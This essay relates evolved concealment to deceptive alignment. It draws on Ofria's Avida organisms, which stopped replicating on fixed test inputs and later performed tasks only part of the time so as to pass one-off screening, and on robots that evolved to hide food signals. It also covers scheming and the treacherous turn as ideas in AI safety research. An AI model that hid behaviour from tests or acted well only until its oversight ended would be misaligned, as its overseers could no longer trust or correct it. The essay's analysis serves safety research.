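# Deception without cognition: what evolved concealment implies for arguments about deceptive alignment

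## What do concealment, deception and deceptive alignment mean here?

Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical failure of AI training in which a model behaves as its developers want because it is trying to look trustworthy, for the sake of a different goal that it expects to pursue later. People debating whether this could happen sometimes cite a case from artificial life, the study of evolving populations of computer programs. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria set up a test that deleted any self-copying program that copied itself faster than its parent, and the programs evolved to stop copying whenever they were in the test. They passed by hiding the property that the test measured, even though they had no minds and no notion of a tester.

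How relevant evolved concealment is to deceptive alignment depends a good deal on what "deception" means, because people use the word for both an insect's camouflage and a swindler's lie.

### Selection and gradient descent

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes that includes Ofria's, takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett three conditions that are enough for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. Things make copies that resemble them, the copying sometimes goes wrong, and some variants leave more copies than others. The material does not matter, so programs in a computer's memory can evolve as animals do. A mutation that would be useful in a hundred generations gets no advantage from that today. Sometimes a researcher decides what counts as success, as a horse breeder does, and sometimes the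 variants compete for memory and processor time. Ofria's programs faced both kinds of selection at once, and the two conflicted because the competition favoured fast copying while his test punished it.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network did. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process many times. In symbols, each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Gradient descent changes one network bit by bit, rather than a population whose members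 breed and die. Like evolution, it responds at each step only to current performance.

The term "selection pressure" can apply to both evolution and training if it means any consistent difference in survival, copying or reinforcement that makes some variants more common than others. In a network, the variants are ways of behaving, and training strengthens some and weakens others.

### Concealment

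Concealment is behaviour that hides a property where showing it would bring a penalty, whether or not anything intends this. In Ofria's experiment, the penalty came from a screening test, a check that removes or penalises variants according to what they do during the check. Concealment often depends on a cue, a feature of the input that differs between the test and ordinary running. Ofria at first gave every program under test the same inputs, and those inputs served as the cue.

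Besides a cue, concealment requires the hidden property to have an off-test benefit, meaning a gain outside the test that feeds back into selection. Fast copying brought this benefit directly, because a program that copied faster in the ordinary environment left more descendants. Without that benefit, a program that hid fast copying from the test would have had no advantage over one that always copied slowly.

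### Functional and strategic deception

The Virginia opossum plays dead when a predator has hold of her. She curls up on her side, her tongue hangs out and turns blue, her breathing and heartbeat slow, and her glands give off a green fluid that smells of rot. Monsó and Danón, in *Death in Mind*, think it unlikely that she knows what she is doing. The behaviour seems to be innate and varies little, which makes it look as automatic as a frightened person's pupils widening. The blue tongue, the smell and the stillness have no reason to occur together except to make her look dead, so the best explanation for the display is that it fooled generations of predators. On Monsó and Danón's account, if any animal is thinking here, it is the predator, because the display works by matching the predator's idea of what a dead animal is like.

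This is functional deception, which is misleading behaviour that exists because misleading others helped in the past. It doesn't require intention. Strategic deception is misleading behaviour that an agent chooses because it expects the false belief to serve its goal. A man who drops to the ground and holds his breath so that an attacker will leave him alone is deceiving strategically. He may look like the opossum from a distance, but he can stop when he sees that the act is failing and try something none of his ancestors ever tried. Nothing about the opossum suggests that she can do this.

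Philosophers disagree on whether the opossum deceives anybody. On the traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The definition requires intention because the dictionary's wording, "to cause to believe what is false", is much too broad. It would count as deceivers both a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp and a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener who takes her to mean C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers, including Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, require intention, but others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow that a person can deceive inadvertently.

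Artiga and Paternotte (2017) take the other side in *Deception*. They accept that an account of deception has to distinguish it from mere error, and they grant that intention does this for humans. But requiring intention excludes fireflies that lure males of another species by imitating the females' flashes, which biologists and ordinary speakers both call deception. They therefore replace intention with function. On their account, a trait is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump. All deception, including human deception, is functional on this view, so they prefer to call the mindless cases "non-intentional".

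Which side is right makes very little difference to questions about AI, because the dispute is over which cases to call "deception". Neither side thinks that the firefly has formed an intention or denies that its flashing works because males mistake it for something else. "Concealment" is the safer term for what Ofria's programs did, since it describes their behaviour without taking a side.

### Deceptive alignment

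The term comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They are concerned with a trained model that is itself an optimiser, one that searches for actions that will further some objective. The objective the model pursues need not be the one on which training scores it. With enough varied training, they argue, the model will have to represent the training objective somewhere, and this can come about in two quite different ways. Training may build the objective into what the model wants. Or the model may learn the objective as a fact about its surroundings, much as an employee learns what the boss likes, and go on wanting something else. In the latter case it has a motive to behave well for as long as bad behaviour would lead training to alter it. Hubinger and colleagues propose that deceptive alignment can occur only if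 three conditions hold:

1. The model has an objective that extends across parameter updates: it cares about what happens after training next changes its weights.
2. The model grasps that something is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training will stop or because of something the model will do.

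Their toy example shows how the conditions fit together. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants corner B to be reached in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first run, the update makes it want A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, training leaves its goal alone, and it can go to B in the other three. Going to A during training is therefore the better strategy whenever more than one run follows training.

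Without the first condition, the agent cares only about the current run and goes straight to B. Without the second, it also goes straight to B, because it sees no connection between what it does now and what it can get later. Without the third, it gains nothing from a temporary show of good behaviour, so it will either always go for B or never do so.

To meet the second condition, a model must represent the pressure it is under, but it need not know that there are engineers or even a training program. Ofria's programs did not represent even that pressure. The third condition marks a sharper difference from evolution. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be hard for a model to discover through exploration that the threat can disappear, so it would have to reason its way there or start with some expectation that selection will eventually end. Ofria's programs needed neither, because every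 new mutant went through the test and, if it survived, ran in the ordinary environment. Over many generations, blind trial and error could fit behaviour to both.

Later definitions put more emphasis on motive. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) describes a model that looks aligned on the training data because "it is actively trying to look aligned for instrumental reasons", that is, as a means to something else. He separates this from plain dishonesty, such as a language model that reproduces a common programming bug although in some sense it knows the correct code. He also borrows a comparison from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child has inherited a company and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who want the child to be pleased with the results whatever they really are, and some are schemers who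 want control of the company for their own purposes and behave well until they have it. Only the schemers correspond to deceptive alignment, which is now also called "scheming". A schemer and a saint do the same things during training, so the definition depends on why the model behaves well, which cannot be determined from its behaviour in training.

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as "attempting to systematically cause a false belief in another entity" to bring about some outcome. It defines deceptive alignment as "when an AI has Misaligned goals and uses Strategic Deception to achieve them". Misaligned goals are those at odds with what the designers intend, whereas Hubinger and colleagues compared the model's objective with the one used to score it in training. Apollo's definition also extends beyond training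 to any process of shaping and oversight, including monitoring after release, and covers deception about abilities as well as goals. One of its examples is a class of students who act as if they love the subject until the exam is over.

Another of Apollo's examples is a model that strategically "forgets" certain learned behaviours during verification checks and resumes them afterwards. Ofria's programs fit that description closely, except for the word "strategically". Apollo treats that word as essential. It would not call a model strategically deceptive for flattering its users if the flattery were only a by-product of its training data.

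But a reader of the post on the forum LessWrong pointed out a gap in this wording, objecting that a misaligned AI could use deception to get what it wants without ever being deceptive about its goals. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* makes the general point with an imagined system that was rewarded in training whenever a bank balance rose. Such a system might learn to send fraudulent emails full of deliberate lies, even if it knew nothing about its own training.

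### Situational awareness and the treacherous turn

That system may lack situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call a model situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that situational awareness comes in degrees, that researchers can test for it through behaviour, and that it is unrelated to awareness in the philosophical sense. It is still much more than sensitivity to a cue. Ofria's programs responded to particular inputs, but they did not know that they were being tested, and they could not have recognised a new test with different inputs from a description of it. Berglund and colleagues worry about that ability because a language model may have read about safety tests before it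 encounters one.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats situational awareness as a likely precondition for deceptive alignment and describes the evidence that language models have it as inconclusive. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports stronger evidence, with steady gains on several benchmarks and models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scoring far above chance and coming closer to human experts. This precondition is therefore at least partly met, although a model can know that it is being tested and have no reason to act on that knowledge.

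The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the "treacherous turn". Suppose developers keep an AI in a closed environment and plan to release it only if it behaves well there. Bostrom argues that good behavior would prove little, because "behaving nicely while in the box is a convergent instrumental goal", useful to friendly and unfriendly systems alike. An unfriendly AI that is clever enough will recognize this, cooperate, and show its real aims only when people can no longer stop it.

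Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes that passage and says that some people find the scenario unrealistic, but that it has already happened at least once, in Ofria's experiment. In a footnote, he defines a treacherous turn as when a system learns to detect monitoring, hides its undesired properties while it is monitored, and shows them when it is not. Ofria's programs meet this definition but not Bostrom's, in which the AI realises that good behaviour will get it out.

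The looser definition combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that selection can produce behaviour that hides something from a test, which a single sound case is enough to show. The second is that a trained model will hide its goals because it foresees a later gain. This is true only if the model has a lasting objective, knows that it is under selection, and expects the selection to end, and Ofria's programs met none of these conditions.

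## What happened when Charles Ofria tested his digital organisms?

The only case that is supposed to show selection producing concealment comes from Avida, research software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Ofria began building it in the summer of 1993 with Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown. Adami had been trying to evolve programs that could solve set mathematical problems in an earlier system, Tierra, but had found it too limited.

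### How Avida works

*Avida*, by Ofria and Wilke, describes how the software of the same name works. Each program, or "digital organism", is a list of typically 50 to 1,000 instructions, drawn from a set of 26. It runs on its own simulated processor, which can hold a few numbers, read numbers in and write numbers out. To reproduce, the program has to set aside memory, copy itself into it one instruction at a time, and split off the copy. Avida places the copy in a world with a fixed number of cells, usually in a cell occupied by another program, which dies. A program that copies itself slowly therefore tends to lose its place to the offspring of faster ones.

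The copying command sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the right one, at a rate the experimenter sets. Every instruction is legal in every position, so a mutant always runs, though it may do nothing useful.

A program can reproduce faster by using fewer instructions per copy or by getting more processor time. Avida gives extra processor time for logic tasks. A program reads in some numbers, combines them and writes out a result. If the result is the correct answer to a rewarded task, the program can execute more instructions than its neighbours in the same time. The AND task, for example, calls for an output with a 1 wherever both inputs have a 1. Avida checks only the output against the inputs, not how the program produced it. In the experiments reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues doubled a program's speed for either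 of the two easiest tasks and multiplied it by 32 for the hardest. The reward takes effect only after the program has divided, and then both parent and offspring run at the new speed.

In an ordinary Avida experiment, the only outside information a program receives is the numbers it reads as input. It cannot read its neighbours' code.

Avida also has a test environment, in which a researcher can run one program alone without disturbing the population. The test ends when the program has produced a working offspring or when time runs out. It needs the time limit because no general method can tell a program that will never reproduce from one that is merely slow. Ofria and Wilke say that the test environment works well in most circumstances but does not properly reflect limited resources or interactions between organisms. Neither weakness caused the problem Ofria encountered.

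### Why Ofria wanted to stop the programs getting faster

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are very frequent. If most mutations break a program, a fast copier produces mainly broken offspring, and a slower program that tolerates mutations can leave more working descendants. Wilke and Adami (2003) report that selection for this tolerance, called mutational robustness, can outweigh selection for speed. A population's average fitness can then rise while its members copy more slowly.

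According to Muehlhauser, the episode was part of the research that Wilke, Ofria and three others published in 2001 under the phrase "survival of the flattest". By Ofria and Wilke's account, the team took 40 strains of evolved programs and let each evolve for another 1,000 generations, once at a low mutation rate and once at a high one. In most pairs, the strain evolved at the high rate copied more slowly. The team then made the two strains compete. The faster strain won consistently at a low mutation rate, but once the rate was high enough, the slower, more robust strain won every time.

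Robustness is hard to study if the programs keep getting better at other things. A population that picks up a new logic task halfway through will do better for a reason unrelated to robustness. Lehman and colleagues say that Ofria wanted to separate the two effects, so he decided to forbid all gains in copying speed.

### The test with fixed inputs

Ofria set Avida to pause at every mutation and run the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Otherwise, Avida let it into the population. This kept slower and broken mutants, which makes sense in a study of how organisms cope with harmful mutations.

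Copying rates stayed flat for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to climb. He eventually traced this to the test inputs, which never changed and had become a cue for the programs to stop copying. In the population, where the inputs varied, the same programs copied faster than their ancestors had. They passed the test because they didn't copy at all during it, so their rate was no higher than the parent's.

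Deleting every mutant that looks fast can produce this result on its own. If a mutation makes a program faster everywhere, including in the test, Avida deletes the program and it leaves no descendants. This eliminates all the straightforward improvements, which would explain the flat period.

Suppose a mutation makes a program's copying fail on the particular numbers used in the test. This does almost no harm in the population, where those numbers rarely appear, and the program passes the test because the test does not reject programs for failing to copy. Some of its descendants may carry the flaw for many generations without benefiting from it. Then one of them acquires a second mutation, which speeds up its copying. It still passes, because its measured copying rate in the test is zero, but in the population it outbreeds the programs around it. Its descendants inherit both mutations, so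 any later improvement in the same line also passes the test.

Lehman and colleagues do not print any of the programs' code, so this order of events is a reconstruction, but the test nearly rules out any other. A mutant that got the speed first would have been deleted before it could get the flaw, and getting both at once would be rare. If the system also took the parent's rate from the test, which the account does not specify, the test would have preserved the flaw once it was common. A mutant that lost the flaw would have looked faster than its parent, which scored zero, and Avida would have deleted it.

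Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms evolved to "recognize" the inputs, but the case requires less than that word suggests. Because the test inputs never changed, any dependence of copying on them would have produced the same result at every test. Avida's language has an instruction that checks whether two stored numbers are equal, and others that make execution jump elsewhere in the program. If such a check came to control the copying loop, and one of its numbers came from the inputs, copying could fail on one set of inputs and run normally on nearly all others.

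Evolving programs have passed other tests by doing nothing. Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for software bugs. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg made it always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. When the experimenters limited programs' processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Ofria's test had the same kind of gap, since it penalised fast copying but accepted organisms that did not copy at all.

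There is separate evidence that Avida programs can evolve to behave differently in different circumstances, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. The International Society for Artificial Life summarises this work on its page about Avida. When researchers subjected populations to changing environments, two kinds of plasticity evolved. Some programs executed the same sequence of code in both environments, and the code happened to succeed in each. Others sensed which environment they were in and executed different code accordingly, much as a human programmer would have written it. Later experimenters killed off the organisms that carried the intermediate steps and found that those steps mattered for whether plasticity evolved. In related work, Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) used digital organisms to study whether periodic resource shortages select for sleep, even though a dormant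 organism is vulnerable to active ones.

Ofria had unintentionally created a changing environment, because the test and the population differed in their inputs and in whether fast replication was an advantage. Plasticity evolved under similar conditions in the later studies, so the first stage of his story is plausible.

### Random inputs, and programs that did the task half the time

After finding the problem, Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary environment. The programs then had no consistent difference between the two to respond to.

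This sort of repair was enough in another experiment from the same collection. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were evolving neural networks that were supposed to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. But food and poison were presented in strict alternation, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and abstaining. Randomising the order solved the problem, because networks could then score well only by learning.

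Randomising the inputs helped Ofria too, but copying rates kept rising. Fast programs still had a large advantage if they passed the test, and they evolved another way to pass it, by performing the speed-giving tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a program that does a task on half of its runs. It has a 50% chance of not doing the task during the test and so passing, after which it and its descendants can benefit from the extra speed in the population.

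The account leaves out where the programs got their randomness, but the most likely source is the inputs themselves. For example, a program that does the task only when a certain digit of an input is 1 will do it on about half of its runs, both in the test and outside it. If the inputs were the source, the repair that removed the cue also provided the randomness.

A small model makes it clearer why this can pay. The numbers are an illustration and have nothing to do with Ofria's data. Suppose a mutant does a speeding task with probability p, drawn afresh on each run. If it does the task under test, Avida deletes it, so it passes with probability 1 − p. In the population, doing the task multiplies its rate of copying by 1 + s, so s = 1 means a doubling. Averaged over many runs, its line grows by a factor of 1 + ps per generation, relative to programs that never do the task. Now take a large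 number of such mutants, test each of them once, and let the survivors breed for n generations. Compared with an equal number of programs that never do the task, their numbers will stand at

(1 − p)(1 + ps)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and s = 1, the test removes half of the mutants. After one generation they are at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the comparison group, and after two they are at 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125, which puts them ahead. The table repeats this calculation for other values of p, with s = 1.

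| Chance of doing the task (p) | Just after the test | After 1 generation | After 2 generations | After 4 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program never passes the test if it always does the task, and gains nothing if it never does. A program that does the task some of the time takes one loss at the test and then gains in every generation afterward. The longer a line goes without another test, the more often it should do the task. For s = 1, the best value of p is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 1/3 after two generations and 0.8 after nine.

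But Ofria's system tested a line again whenever it mutated, and he was interested in high mutation rates, which Ofria and Wilke put at one or more mutations per genome per generation. In the harshest case, every member of every generation is tested, and the growth factor per generation falls to (1 − p)(1 + ps). The line then grows only if s is greater than 1/(1 − p). A line that does the task half the time, for example, grows only if the task more than triples its copying rate. If s is 1 or less, the line can't grow at any value of p. If the task quadruples the copying rate (s = 3), the line grows for any p between zero and two thirds, and it grows fastest, by a third each generation, when p is one third.

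Rewards of that size are normal in Avida. In the 2003 experiments by Lenski and colleagues, seven of the nine rewarded tasks multiplied a program's speed by four or more, although Ofria's settings a few years earlier may have differed. The harshest case may be too harsh, because it compares every descendant with the slow ancestor, whereas Ofria's rule compared each mutant with its own parent. If the parent's recorded rate already included the speed-up, a child with the same speed-up was no faster than its parent and could pass while doing the task openly. The line would then have had to evade the test only once for each new gain, as in the table.

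The programs that stopped copying relied on a cue to behave differently under test, whereas the programs that did a task half the time behaved the same way everywhere. The latter got through because the test sampled their behaviour only once, while they were rewarded for it repeatedly in the population. It is slightly generous to say that any of them hid something, since a program that passed had simply not done the task on that run. Selection favoured inconsistency because, in this setting, an inconsistent program was harder to catch than a consistently fast one.

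### The repair that worked

Ofria finally stopped replication rates from rising when he no longer judged the organisms in a separate test. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and had the system eliminate, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

This closes both routes. If the system judges how fast a program copies in the population, the program gains nothing by copying slowly on the test's inputs and quickly on others. Passing one test by luck doesn't help either, because the line benefits only when the program copies faster, and the system then removes it. Comparing an organism with its ancestors, not just its parent, also prevents a line from building up speed through a series of gains that each become the new baseline. In the model, this removes the factor 1 + ps and with it the off-test benefit.

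Avida researchers have since used the same kind of test on newborn mutants for the opposite purpose, to weed out harmful mutations. Concealment was less of a risk there, because a harmful mutation that passed the test would still have slowed its carrier down in the population. Selection would therefore not have favoured programs that hid such mutations from the test.

### How good is the evidence?

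All of this comes from two paragraphs in a collection of anecdotes. They are first-hand in that Ofria is one of the collection's many co-authors. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32, and they describe the result as fact-checked. Because they chose the stories for being surprising, the collection can show that something happened, but not how often it happens when people run tests like Ofria's.

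The paragraphs about the test appeared some 17 years after the study they belong to, and they omit nearly all the details a reader would need to check them, including how many populations behaved this way, how many generations it took, how far copying rates rose and what the genomes were. Ofria and Wilke's summary of the 2001 study doesn't mention the test or its failure either. In their chapter, they warn generally that if experimenters make a mistake, "the organisms will exploit it", but they give a different example. Avida's inputs were originally only 16 bits long, and programs evolved that guessed at random because guessing often took less time than working out the answer. Lengthening the inputs to 32 bits fixed the problem. They add that not all such "cheating" will be so easy to identify and prevent, which is consistent with the later account but doesn't confirm it.

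Retellings of the case add no evidence for it. Muehlhauser heard about it from Carl Shulman, who had seen it in a Chinese social media post and then traced it to the 2018 collection.

Avida could have supplied much better evidence than this. Discover (2005) reported that the software automatically records every mutation in every organism. Lenski and colleagues used these records to study how the hardest logic task, EQU, evolved. The task evolved in 23 of their 50 populations, and in one of those they traced the line of descent through all 344 steps from the ancestor to the most common final program. They also replaced each of the 60 instructions in the first program in that line that could do EQU, one at a time, with a blank. For 35 of the instructions, this destroyed the ability. Running the same test on one of Ofria's programs would have shown which instructions stopped the copying, and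 whether the program had evolved a dedicated check on its inputs or something cruder.

The series of repairs supports the anecdote because it amounts to a rough experiment. Randomising the inputs helped, as expected if the fixed inputs were the cue. Continuous tracking then ended the remaining gains, as expected if they came from getting past a one-off test. The separate work on plasticity also supports the first stage. The second stage has less support because it depends on how large the rewards were and how often the system retested each line, and the account includes neither.

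It is reasonable to believe that selection produced concealment in Ofria's experiment, at least in the version with fixed inputs, but any estimate of how readily it does so would be rash. Measuring this would not be very difficult, because Avida is open source and a repeat would need little more than an isolated test with constant inputs, a rule that deletes the faster mutants, and a record of the lineages that pass the test.

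## Did evolved robots also learn to hide information?

Researchers in Lausanne have published the kind of record that Ofria's anecdote lacks, though for a different sort of concealment. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) bred simulated robots that competed for food. They repeated the experiment in 20 separate populations and measured how much the robots revealed about the food's location. Most of the robots evolved to keep a light switched off when they were at the food, which made the food harder for competitors to find.

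### How the experiment worked

In each trial, ten robots spent one minute in a square arena three metres on a side. Food stood near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost points at the same rate at the poison. Each robot also had a ring that could light up blue and a camera that saw red and blue in all directions. Lighting up carried no penalty, and the experimenters did not assign the light a meaning.

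A very simple neural network controlled each robot. It had 11 inputs: one for food, one for poison, eight for the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the robot's view, and one that never changed. Each input connected directly to three outputs. Two drove the robot's tracks, and the third switched its light on or off. The robot's 33 genes set the strengths of these 33 connections. A strongly negative connection from the food input to the light output, for example, would make a robot less likely to light up at the food. The strengths stayed fixed for a robot's life, so individual robots did not learn anything, and their behaviour changed only through selection from one generation to the next.

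Each population had 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. After ten trials, the 200 robots with the highest scores supplied the genes for the next generation. The system recombined and mutated these genes, then assigned the new robots to groups at random, so robots in the same group were not close relatives. This went on for 500 generations. The experiment ran in a simulation of real robots' physics. In an earlier version, described in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) had loaded evolved genomes into real robots and seen the same behaviour.

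### How the light gave the food away

The genes were random at the start, so the robots lit up at random. Once they had evolved to find the food and stay there, they gathered around it, and their random flashes made that area brighter than the rest of the floor. Mitri and colleagues confirmed this in a control experiment that prevented selection for signalling by making every robot light up at random, half of the time. After the second generation, blue light was always brighter near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, robots tended to approach it.

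To measure how good a guide it was, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light and counted how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, the uncertainty about the direction of the food is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

H is largest, at ln 4 or about 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The information index is the fraction of that uncertainty that the light removes:

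I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39

The index is 0 if the light provides no information about the food's direction and 1 if it reveals the direction completely. For example, the index would be 0.12 if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. A robot guessing at random would pick the right quarter 25% of the time.

Robots that followed the light to the food made it harder for those already there to feed, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away. In the main experiment, where the robots' use of the light could evolve, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell steeply until about generation 46. From generation 53 on, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

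### Why some robots still lit up

The hiding never became complete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. Robots also kept approaching blue light, though only weakly, averaging 0.06 on a scale from −1 (always moving away) to 1 (always approaching), compared with 0.2 in the control experiment.

Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if others come. While the light was a good guide to food, robots followed it readily, so lighting up there was harmful. As more robots went dark at the food, the light became a poorer guide and robots followed it less, so a robot that still lit up lost little. Mutation kept producing such robots, and selection became less and less effective at removing them.

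A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Let q be the share of robots that light up at the food, and u the share that mutation adds each generation. If lighting up carries a fixed penalty s, selection removes about sq of them per generation, and the two balance at q = u/s. With u = 0.001 and s = 0.1, 1% of the robots light up. Now suppose the penalty is 0.1q, so that it shrinks as lighting up becomes rarer. Selection then removes about 0.1q² per generation, and the balance is at q = √(u/0.1), or 10%, ten times the share under the fixed penalty.

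The data only partly fit this explanation. Robots became less attracted to blue light between generations 36 and 200, while in the control experiment they became more attracted to it. The pressure to stop emitting light near the food was also stronger when robots followed the light more, as the explanation predicts, but the correlation was weak (0.13 on average) and significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

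A further experiment cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. In the calculation, this would eventually make lighting up a hundred times rarer with a fixed penalty and ten times rarer with a shrinking one. The time robots spent lit up near the food fell by only a third, from 12% to 8%. Two hundred and fifty generations may have been too few, since a shrinking penalty also slows the decline. The light remained as good a guide as before because the robots had become better foragers and more of them gathered at the food. The feedback probably contributed to the incomplete hiding, but these results don't show how much.

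Concealment in nature may also have physical limits. Mitri and colleagues give the example of a small rodent that rustles as it crosses the forest floor at night, which helps a bird of prey find it. The rodent can't move silently, though natural selection can change how it moves or make it avoid the noisiest ground.

### What concealment from competitors requires

The robots hid the food because they gained nothing from each other's success. Floreano and colleagues had already shown how much this affects robots' behavior. They varied whether the robots in a group were clones or unrelated, and whether the next generation came from the best individuals or the best groups. They evolved 20 populations under each of the four combinations and compared them with robots whose blue lights did not work.

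In three of the combinations, useful signals evolved and working lights improved the robots' scores, by 7% to 17% according to Mitri's doctoral thesis. Among clones selected as groups, for example, robots in 12 of the 20 populations lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light. Only unrelated robots selected as individuals scored lower with working lights than without, by 4.7%, and in all 20 populations they tended to light up away from the food.

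Kinship removes the conflict of interest because a clone that follows the light carries the same genes as the robot that lit up, so those genes can spread even if the signaller gets pushed aside. Selecting whole groups has a similar effect. A robot's genes are passed on only if its group does well, and keeping the other members from the food doesn't help the group.

*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) reports a later experiment with five degrees of kinship and 30 populations for each. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their light indicated where the food was. Kinship hardly changed the total amount of light but did change where the robots lit up, so counting flashes would have been a poor way to judge their honesty.

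The same study tested whether concealment depends on other robots being able to see the light. In one version, the robots could not see blue, so lighting up had no effect on any robot's score. Among unrelated robots, the light was a better guide to the food in this version than when they could see it. The robots' lights still indicated the food's location by accident, and there was no selection against this because no other robot could see them.

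Being found must also harm the robot, and the evidence for this is less direct. Crowding is the obvious harm, but all of these experiments kept space at the food scarce. An experiment with enough room for every robot would show whether concealment disappears when crowding does.

Research on living organisms also supports the role of conflict. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports that, in a selection experiment with bacteria that communicate by chemical signals, signalling partly broke down when the bacteria were less closely related. It attributes this to cheats exploiting signals produced by others, which is closer to freeloading than to hiding.

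*The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) presents a mathematical model closer to the robots' situation, in which insects attack plants. A damaged plant may release chemicals that warn its neighbours, which are also its competitors. In the model, plants evolve to suppress these chemicals if the neighbours' net gain from the warning is greater than the plant's own loss from suppressing it. That loss gives plants a reason to hide incompletely, which the robots lacked because they could switch off their lights without any such loss. Plants in the model can also send false alarms, but these don't last because the neighbours evolve to ignore them.

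*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that competing language-model agents drifted towards deception when they were optimised only for winning. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about deception, so their behaviour is weaker evidence than the robots' of what selection can produce from scratch.

### Did the robots deceive each other?

Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, use a similar set-up of simulated foragers with lights. They distinguish dishonesty, where a forager lights up away from food, from information suppression, where it stays dark at food. Floreano and colleagues interpreted their genetically unrelated robots as dishonest in this sense. They called the signals deceptive and suggested that lighting up far from the food had evolved to reduce competition near it. The press repeated this interpretation, as in National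 Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*.

In her thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) withdrew that description. She concluded that the "robots did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing the signal. On average, the robots still approached blue light after 500 generations, which supports her conclusion, because selection should have made them avoid the light if it had misled them on the whole.

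Mitri attributes the robots' lower scores with working lights to the 2.3% that had the most extreme responses to blue light. These scored close to zero, while the rest did about as well as the best robots. But a group that small would lower the average by only about 2%, roughly half of the loss, so some robots may have followed a light to the wrong place. There is much stronger evidence that the robots concealed information at the food than that they used the light as a decoy.

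### How a test differs from a competitor

The calculation with the fixed penalty is a better guide to how far concealment from a test would go than the robots' incomplete hiding. In Ofria's experiment, Avida deleted fast mutants whether they were common or rare, so the pressure to hide from the test did not weaken as hiding spread, unlike the pressure on the robots. Where hiding is possible at all, a constant test should push it further than competitors do.

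A test is also harder to hide from in one respect, because a system with something to hide needs either a cue that it is being tested or some luck to pass. The robots didn't need to detect when they were being watched, because their competitors could see them throughout the trial. They only had to respond to being at the food, which a single sensor detected. Hiding also had no drawback for them, since a robot at the food kept feeding with its light off.

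The robots' competitors evolved to follow the light less once it became a poor guide, whereas a test for deception stays the same until somebody redesigns it. Mitri suggests that similar feedback may occur in animal societies that punish cheats. If policing makes cheating rare, policing brings less benefit and weakens, so some cheating survives. A fixed test has no such feedback, but the people running it could introduce it by testing less often whenever they found little deception.

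## Can something deceive without a mind?

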